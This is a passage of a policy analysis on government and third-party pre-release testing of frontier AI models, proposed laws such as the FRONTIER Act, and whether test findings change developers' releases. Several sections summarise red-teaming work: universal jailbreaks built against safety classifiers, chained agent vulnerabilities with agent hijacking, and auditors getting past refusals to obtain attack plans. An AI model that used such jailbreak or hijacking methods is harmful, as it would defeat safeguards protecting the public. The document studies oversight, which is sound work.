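The reply is less convincing as a prediction of what developers will do. D depends on how customers, journalists and courts actually assign blame, and most of them will never read AISI's disclaimers. After a disaster, the developer could truthfully say that it had given its model to some of the best testers in the world and that they had raised no alarm. That defense might save its reputation even if it is philosophically weak. It might also help in court, depending on the law, including whether legislators have created a safe harbor, a rule that shields companies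 that took specified steps.

The reply also assumes that the developer decides whether to release a model. That is true in Britain, but in the United States, OpenAI waited for the administration's "green light" before it released GPT-5.6 widely. If the model had then caused serious harm, OpenAI could have said that the government had approved the release. Under the IAEA's rule, the operator remains responsible even when it has formal permission, but operators and regulators have to know such a rule in advance. The obvious place for one is the White House's framework, which was still unpublished in October 2026.

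Thompson admits that his remedy for the problem of many hands is to add more hands, provided that each has a precisely defined job. He wants overseers whose only job is oversight, and separate agencies for tasks that conflict. An access agreement could apply the same idea by listing the tests that a developer must finish and hand over before officials start theirs. Officials could then see whether the company had done its share, and the company would find it harder to treat the government's test as a substitute for its own.

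Supporters could also accept the whole argument and ask for a higher P, for instance by asking that every serious finding be published. A voluntary system limits how high P can go. In the illustration, taking part saves the developer money as long as P is below D. When P equals D, the public gets the full benefit of the second tester and the developer gains nothing by taking part. If P exceeds D, the developer is better off refusing access.

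## The view that testing should be a legal duty, whoever performs it

Supporters of a legal duty think the main fault in the current system is that it is voluntary. A developer can refuse access if it expects to lose more than it gains from a government test, and a legal duty would remove that option. Supporters care less about whether officials or private firms do the testing. They want the law to make developers show that their most capable models are safe enough and have an outsider check the evidence.

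In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026). The coalition called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but objected that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. A few weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

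### Three versions of the duty

The law could require a government-supervised test of each new model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described an early version called a "release gate". Independent testers, such as the government institutes, would evaluate a model, and regulators would then decide whether the developer could release it. If the evidence was insufficient, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

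The government could instead license private verifiers and require developers to use one. The verifiers would do the technical work, so the government would not have to outbid AI companies for as many specialists, but the verifiers might depend on those companies for their income.

An audit of the whole company covers its models and also how it makes decisions, how it protects the models from theft and how its own staff use them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testing models alone is not enough, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A model that does well in every test can still be stolen from a badly protected server.

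### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law in force. Under it, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The provider arranges and pays for the tests. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but for models already on the market, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

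Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this if a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISI have no such powers. But the Act doesn't require companies to submit each new model for testing or get permission before releasing it. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks at about the time of release, but not the model itself.

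California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require outside testing. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it aligned the law with California's.

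Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September, California passed another law under which the state will officially recognize qualified verifiers, but companies don't have to use them.

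None of these laws gives a government routine access to models before release. That access still depends on the voluntary agreements with AISI and CAISI, and on Executive Order 14409. Lehane, of OpenAI, thinks federal experts, rather than states, should do technical reviews of models before release. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require the reviews.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's "blueprint for a federal framework", published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. The developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

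Because developers would have to publish CAISI's findings, they would have more reason to find faults before CAISI does.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, is the most thorough critique. It examines each provision of the blueprint and concludes that the "mandatory" test is closer to advice. Khan thinks disclosure and later lawsuits would be enough for most of the framework. But they would do little about a catastrophe, because disclosure doesn't stop a release that CAISI has warned against and a lawsuit can't undo the damage afterward.

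Khan also objects to the blueprint's rule on deadlines. If CAISI failed to finish an evaluation in time, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

A rough calculation shows how much would depend on CAISI's size. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, every model needs a 30-day evaluation, and the legal deadline is also 30 days. CAISI would have 30 evaluations a year, or an average load of a = 30 × 30/365 ≈ 2.5 at a time. If it has c teams and the models arrive at random, Erlang's loss formula, originally devised for telephone exchanges, gives the share of models that arrive when every team is busy:

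(aᶜ/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

With three teams, developers could release 28% of their models without a completed evaluation. With five teams, the figure falls to 7%. It would be lower if minor updates didn't need a full evaluation, and higher if rival companies timed their launches close together.

Under the blueprint's liability principle, the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and not provide "blanket safe harbors". This would rule out a law that excused developers from all responsibility because CAISI had tested their models. But Khan points out that the principle doesn't define a severe harm, specify who could sue or set the standard of care a developer must meet. It also leaves open whether following the framework would protect a developer in court or only count as evidence that the developer had been careful. A narrower safe harbor might still be compatible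 with the principle.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a rival one modeled on aviation, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would allow the government to act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

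### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on licensed private verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and as of October it had not moved past introduction.

The bill would require developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a risk report by the time they release a new model. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

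The verifier would assess the company's precautions as a whole, including those for internal use, and decide whether they were good enough that the expected benefits of the company's models outweighed the catastrophic risks. This is partly a political judgment. Two equally competent verifiers could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree about how much medical progress would justify it. Kalkar and colleagues would not have verifiers make such judgments, and want their findings treated as "evidence, not verdicts".

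Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the Commerce Department would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't have it softened first. The public would get a redacted copy. But the bill doesn't require a verifier to test each model before release. Leading developers release about one model every two months, so roughly three could come out between regular reports. The verifier would have seven days to report new information that overturned an earlier favorable finding, and officials could order extra assessments.

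A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, internal use or development. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could request a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

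The bill's procedure would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would set the kind of public standard that was missing when officials took Fable 5 off the market, at least for restrictions based on that risk. Officials might still be able to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

The bill gives developers no immunity from lawsuits, but it protects verifiers almost completely. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct had caused it. A verifier that was merely careless would be more likely to lose its license, which officials would have to revoke if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended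 an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to report faults. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and the bill has no rule against replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

The bill has some other weaknesses:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write most of the rules, but the bill creates the post in a definition and provides no budget beyond registration fees. An essay on the forum LessWrong makes this complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.
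- The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape the law until Congress changed it. Belfield conceded in 2024 that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for rules based on computing power.
- States could no longer enforce their own rules on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill sets no later date for this ban to start, whereas developers would get a year to publish their frameworks. California's requirements could therefore lapse well before the federal ones began. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint.

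OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senate negotiators have considered a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

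### Auditing the company, and paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any major deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general, which matches the best current practice. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second level in the near term. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a company determined to mislead its auditor might well succeed.

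Auditors would get access to internal records, staff and details of how the company trains its models. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. They would encourage audits mainly through insurance and government purchasing, so their plan is the least compulsory of the four. A company that didn't need government contracts could perhaps avoid an audit.

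Companies would probably still pay their own auditors under this plan, at least at first. To stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, and they call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose an alternative in which companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay a verifier for each job. The verifier would earn the same whether or not it found problems, and it couldn't sell the company advice on how to fix them. A company could object to a verifier that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

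This would deal much better than the FRONTIER Act with the problem that ruined credit ratings in the 2000s. But Congress would have to create the fund, and most of the institutions it would need don't exist. The people who wrote the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they may benefit if such evaluation becomes compulsory.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) conclude from a study of African evaluation projects and international joint tests that evaluators' independence depends on their control over their methods and what they publish, as well as on their funding.

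| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who sees the results | Who can block a release | Who stays liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Taxpayers for CAISI's tests; the developer for audits | The law names CAISI; the developer hires its auditor | CAISI, the developer and the public | Nobody | The developer, for "severe harms" |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The Commerce Department and the developer; the public gets a redacted copy | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | The developer; the verifier is nearly immune |
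| Company audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Probably the company, until someone finds a better model | Probably the company, under standard terms | The company and some regulators; the public gets a summary or redacted copy | Nobody | The developer; good-faith auditors get limited protection |
| Pooled fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Companies, through a compulsory fund | An independent administrator | The company and an oversight body; the public gets a short statement | Regulators or courts, if other laws allow it | Courts decide, with the findings as evidence |

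### Medicines

American drug companies run and pay for the clinical trials of their own products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the results, and a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. FDA staff can reanalyze the company's data and inspect the trial sites. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund these reviews. They owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and they can't choose the reviewer.

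Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

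OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines is closer to the 1938 law than to the one that replaced it. It is weaker than the 1938 law in one respect, because Kelsey's objections could keep a drug off the market, while a company could still release its model after an equally skeptical reviewer at CAISI published her doubts.

### Aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers also have to prove that their designs are safe, but in the United States they do some of the official checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

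Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in some conditions so that the plane would handle like older 737s. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at low speeds too. Some FAA test staff knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for certification did not.

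MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the agency to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. A House investigation blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

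Delegation was only one cause, because an FAA engineer with the same outdated information could have made the same mistake. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### What carries over to AI

Much of this doesn't transfer to AI. A drug stays the same after approval, and an airliner changes slowly, but developers change their models all the time. Drug trials can measure side effects in people similar to those who will take the drug. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often parts fail, and must keep the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can make such an estimate for an AI model, partly because the people trying to misuse it will adapt to its safeguards. Copying the FDA's long trials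 or the FAA's numerical limits would therefore achieve little.

The drug laws still show that a company can pay for the review of its own product if it can't choose the reviewer and owes the money whatever the result. The pooled fund meets both conditions, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't, because it lets the developer choose the verifier. The drug laws also show that a reviewer with too little time needs the power to delay approval. Otherwise a company may do best by giving a busy agency an incomplete file.

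The 737 MAX shows the danger of certifying one version of a product and releasing another. The same could happen with AI without any deception. AISI's April 2026 results, for example, were for an early version of Mythos Preview. Developers should therefore have to tell testers about any important change, and the law should define what counts as important. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to write such a definition within 180 days.

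In both industries, the maker still has a duty to make a safe product after an official check, though in American courts how far approval protects the maker from lawsuits depends on the product.

### Objections and replies

A legal duty to test models could delay their release. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, during which a leading AI developer might release five models. Even a 30-day review would take up half the usual time between releases, though some of it would overlap with the developer's own final checks, and small updates might not need a new review. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the wait, but a verifier might not see a dangerous model until after its release. Delays can also happen under a voluntary system, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6. A company might well prefer a fixed legal deadline to an open-ended wait for the White House.

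Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. A law that demanded proof of safety on these points might stop every new frontier model, but it would more likely lead developers to write long documents that only look like proof. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what testers can already measure and adding requirements as methods improve. American drug law developed similarly, requiring proof of safety first and proof of effectiveness 24 years later.

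They would also let a verifier report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer couldn't get a good result by withholding information. Someone would then have to decide whether the developer could release the model anyway. If the developer has the burden of proof, it shouldn't be allowed to, but most of these proposals would not forbid it. OpenAI would let the developer decide, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials intervene only when they found an imminent catastrophic risk, so doubt would count in the developer's favor. Only a release gate like Belfield's would put the burden of proof fully on the developer, and today's tests are less able to support that proposal than any of the others.

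**Capture by large companies.** Regulators may come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Khan sees the biggest danger in the technical benchmarks. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the industry, and whoever defines the benchmark for a risk largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it tests. Kalkar and colleagues add that the few qualified private evaluators often know the companies' staff socially and think about risk in the same way. Smaller companies might struggle to pay for audits that larger ones could easily afford.

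The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare small companies most of the cost. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill applies only to a "handful" of companies. Khan would require published methods, public consultation and limits on people moving between CAISI and industry. She also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a new private industry. These measures would reduce the danger but not remove it. But the voluntary system is hardly better protected, since the White House showed its 2026 testing framework to several large companies and kept it from the public.

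If American companies must wait for tests while Chinese ones do not, China could catch up. Obernolte replies that clear rules will help the United States keep its lead. Clear rules could plausibly help companies whose customers want assurance, but he offers no evidence that this benefit would outweigh the delays.

The direct cost of testing would be small. Based on an earlier House draft, Khan estimates that CAISI's likely budget would be about $100 million a year. If five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier split that budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.6% of the minimum a company must spend on AI to be in that tier. Lost time would matter more, especially if a rival released a similar model during the wait.

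A law could also cover foreign developers that sell in the American market, as the EU's does in Europe. The American law would be much harder to enforce against a foreign company that puts a model online for anyone to download. For example, it might not have given officials access to Kimi K3 before its release.

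## Do government findings change what developers do?

Supporters of government testing expect a developer that receives a bad test result to fix the problem. Those who want a legal duty point out that it may release the model on schedule anyway, and critics of outsourcing expect it to do less testing of its own next time. There is good evidence that developers fix flaws, but no publicly documented case of a finding by either institute delaying a release. The evidence about developers' own testing is indirect.

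### Flaws that developers fixed

Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025, after working with AISI and CAISI for about a year.

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites on a customer's behalf, and used the time to learn how the system worked. After the product launched in July 2025, CAISI tested it and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and posed as the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported this at once, and OpenAI fixed the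 flaws within one business day.

According to OpenAI's first-hand account, CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that mistake to OpenAI's engineers, which would make the episode more impressive because a government test would have overturned the company's own judgment. In either version, the fix came after the launch, so the finding can't have affected OpenAI's decision to release the product.

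From May to August 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It could see the monitoring models' reasoning, which helped it find weak points faster, and it could keep refining universal jailbreaks because account bans were suspended. AISI also tested the whole product as well as the model, and found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

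OpenAI responded to some of the reports by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. It didn't say how many reports led to a fix.

Both institutes also tested the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic gave the testers documents, classifier scores and model versions, which they used to develop a universal jailbreak. It exposed a general weakness, and the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the one exploit. This is probably the largest change a developer has publicly credited to government testers. Other findings led to patches and better detection. Anthropic was still working on the most recent finding, another universal jailbreak, when it published its account.

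A fix is more valuable if a real attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Some of AISI's findings depended on special access that real attackers would lack. CAISI's discovery in ChatGPT Agent was the most valuable of the 2025 findings by this measure, because CAISI attacked the same product that customers were using. Its early look at the design must have helped, though.

The main weakness in this evidence is that the companies chose which findings to describe. The institutes published only short notices. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details, and so does UK AISI's notice. Even the institute's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post and not in UK AISI's notice. The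 companies had good reasons to leave out flaws they hadn't fixed, since publishing those would embarrass them and help attackers. OpenAI could have written much the same account whether it had fixed every flaw UK AISI reported or only half of them.

The accounts show that government findings sometimes lead to fixes, but not how often. There is little independent evidence. CyberScoop quotes Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, as saying that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with each release. He didn't credit the institutes with this, and developers had many other reasons to improve.

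A government body that doesn't depend on the companies for access can publish whatever it finds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026. GAO reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that in every case its staff obtained feasible information for planning a violent attack in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded each time, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but the staff got past them with common techniques. The attacks involved explosives, firearms and a drone, whereas AISI and CAISI have concentrated on hacking and biology. The companies' years of cooperation with those institutes had evidently left serious gaps in other areas. GAO identified the platforms in its results only by letter, so customers can't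 tell which one did worst on which kind of attack.

### Releases that someone delayed or restricted

Fixing a flaw takes some engineering time, but a developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. A delay would therefore be stronger evidence than a fix that a finding had changed the developer's plans. Developers or officials held back models on at least five occasions in 2026.

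| When | Model | What happened | Publicly known reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | No general release | Anthropic's view of the model's capabilities | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 unavailable from June 12 to July 1 | A jailbreak report from Amazon | Commerce Department |
| June–July | GPT-5.6 | 13 days with trusted partners only | A White House request, with no published finding | OpenAI and the White House |
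| August–September | GPT-6 Astra | Slower development, then limits on its strongest cyber tools | OpenAI's internal evaluations | OpenAI |
| November | A new Anthropic model | Six-week delay | Anthropic's finding that its classifiers fell short | Anthropic |

In three of the five cases, the developer acted on its own assessment. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its "large increase in capabilities". AISI had tested an early version of the model. The results may have reinforced Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic didn't give them as the reason.

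OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August after its own tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's preparedness framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards before work could continue at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. OpenAI also paused some frontier training that summer after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The accident happened while OpenAI had its usual safeguards switched off for a test. No government finding is publicly known to have led to a pause.

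The most recent delay has a similar explanation. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back a new model for six weeks and limiting its own employees' use of it. He explained that the company had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and added that it might extend the delay in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

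Fable 5 is the most revealing case, because a government tester did have a worrying result before the release. Anthropic's June 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), disclosed that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic launched the model that day anyway. It had some grounds for confidence, since members of the public had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards, and neither they nor the private testers had found one. According to the company, nobody had found one by June 30 either. But a tester that is still making progress when its time runs out has probably not found the worst problem, and Anthropic could have given AISI a few more weeks.

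The American government didn't intervene before Anthropic launched Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given officials the planned date several times and they did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). After the launch, Amazon called senior officials on the evening of June 11 about a jailbreak it had found. At least five other companies also called, and Fable 5 was offline by the following night.

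People still disagree about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

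If Anthropic's description is right, a narrow jailbreak found by Amazon got a model withdrawn within about a day, but progress by government testers at AISI toward a much broader one had no visible effect. This may have depended more on who heard about the findings than on how serious they were. Amazon reached people who could call on the Commerce Department's export powers, whereas AISI had reported to the developer, which was free to go ahead.

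Anthropic then cited the government's testing in its own defense. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and AISI had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This was accurate, but the statement left out AISI's progress toward one, which Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier.

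CAISI became involved later, when it reviewed Anthropic's safeguards before the government lifted its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

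In the clearest public case linking a government test to a model's availability, the test may therefore have helped the model return to the market. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its opinion also counts against the decision to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware argues that the fix, a filter built for one known technique, does nothing about techniques nobody has discovered yet. The 2025 redesign of Anthropic's safeguards went further because it addressed a whole class of weaknesses.

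### What the lack of a documented delay shows

Government findings may have delayed releases without the public knowing. CAISI doesn't publish its results on new American models, and some of its testing is classified. A company that postpones a launch also has a reason to present the delay as its own decision, because crediting the government would mean admitting it nearly released something unsafe. The White House looked at GPT-5.6 before approving its release, but the public doesn't know what officials found or whether it affected the release date.

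Small delays would be especially hard to notice, because outsiders can't tell when a company misses a launch date it never announced. AISI and OpenAI were still finding and fixing flaws in the months before GPT-5 came out, and some of those fixes may have delayed the release by a few days.

Suppose government findings have delayed four releases. If each delay had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each had a four-in-five chance, it would be 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2%. Long delays to important models probably have the higher chance of becoming public, since reporters learned of Amazon's calls to the White House within two days. The institutes are therefore unlikely to have often caused long delays, but they could easily have caused several short ones.

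Advocates of legally required testing say the public can't currently rely on a bad government result to delay a release, and the record supports them on this point. Amodei seems to want this to change. In the same November essay, he suggested that new legislation could let CAISI determine when a pause in training is warranted. He also hoped Anthropic's example would lead other developers to call for a larger halt, and said Anthropic would not simply stand by while competitors passed it.

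### Whether developers test more or less themselves

Critics of outsourcing worry that developers will test less because officials also test. Outsiders can't see the testing plans and budgets that would settle this, so the next best evidence is the system cards and other safety reports that developers publish when they release a model.

For Fable 5, Anthropic ran its own tests of capabilities, alignment and safeguards. Private testers also attacked the safeguards, and one found that the model refused all of the tester's harmful cyber requests, even when they were combined with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic, the private testers, the US government and AISI together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. Anthropic's announcement and later statement don't divide those hours between the company and outsiders, or specify how many days AISI's "brief" window lasted.

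Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, leads with the company's own evaluations of biological risk, hacking and the ability to do AI research. On AI research, it adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". The company was hardly outsourcing its judgment, since it also reached that conclusion itself, but a test that only confirms the company's view doesn't change its decision.

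On November 9, Anthropic announced the next versions of its strongest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card includes a report by the private tester METR on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

Outsiders learn less from OpenAI's description of its tests. OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as part of its evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than earlier models. The phrase covers the company's staff, private contractors and any government testers, so a reader can't tell who found what.

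Google has been even less forthcoming. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the company's approach to four kinds of severe risk, including hacking and harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside help "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. When Gemini 3 came out, Mowshowitz complained that Google hadn't named its external testers, so he couldn't verify whether they included any government institute. Google DeepMind did not sign its agreement with CAISI until six months later, in May 2026.

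None of these accounts describes a government result that clearly replaced one of the developer's own. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments likewise describes evaluations by AISI, CAISI and METR as "additional testing". Testing related to nuclear weapons is an exception, because the law prevents companies from doing all of it themselves.

A case from September 2026 suggests the same thing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after its release. Anthropic released the model together with Fable 5.1 and published its own pre-deployment evaluations, as it had for earlier models. If it had been relying on AISI for part of its testing, it would have had to fill the gap or delay the model, so AISI's work had apparently been an addition to Anthropic's own. This eases the concern that companies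 outsource their testing to governments, but it is less reassuring about accountability, because a company that can release a model without a government test can probably also release one after a bad result.

Developers' own safety work seems to be growing. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. After the government forced the model offline, Anthropic set up a new program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised government testers earlier access to its safeguards, staff to work alongside them and a significant amount of computing power. By November it had embedded people from METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what Amodei called "employee-like access"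 to its models.

We can't tell from this growth whether government testing reduces developers' efforts. Models became much more dangerous over the same period, so developers would have needed to test more even if AISI and CAISI had never existed. If a company raised its testing from 1,000 hours per model to 2,000, but would have raised it to 3,000 without government testing, then government testing still reduced its effort. The work that followed the withdrawal of Fable 5 is better evidence for the effect of penalties than of tests. As in the earlier model of developer effort, a company tests more when it has more to lose from a flaw that everyone missed.

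There is better evidence that some government findings make a developer's own tests more demanding. OpenAI tested its monitoring systems against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had discovered, and used the results to strengthen those systems. For Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which check whether known jailbreaks still work. Once a developer adds a government tester's attacks to its regression tests, it can repeat them on every new model, including models the government never tests.

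## Can the testers be independent when access is voluntary?

A government tester can influence a developer only if it gets the model and can report honestly on what it finds. Developers can withhold models from a tester whose reports embarrass them, and politicians can cut the tester's budget, replace its director or stop it from publishing. Protecting the tester from politicians wouldn't stop companies from withholding models, and a minister could still suppress its reports even if it had a legal right to every new model.

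### Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1

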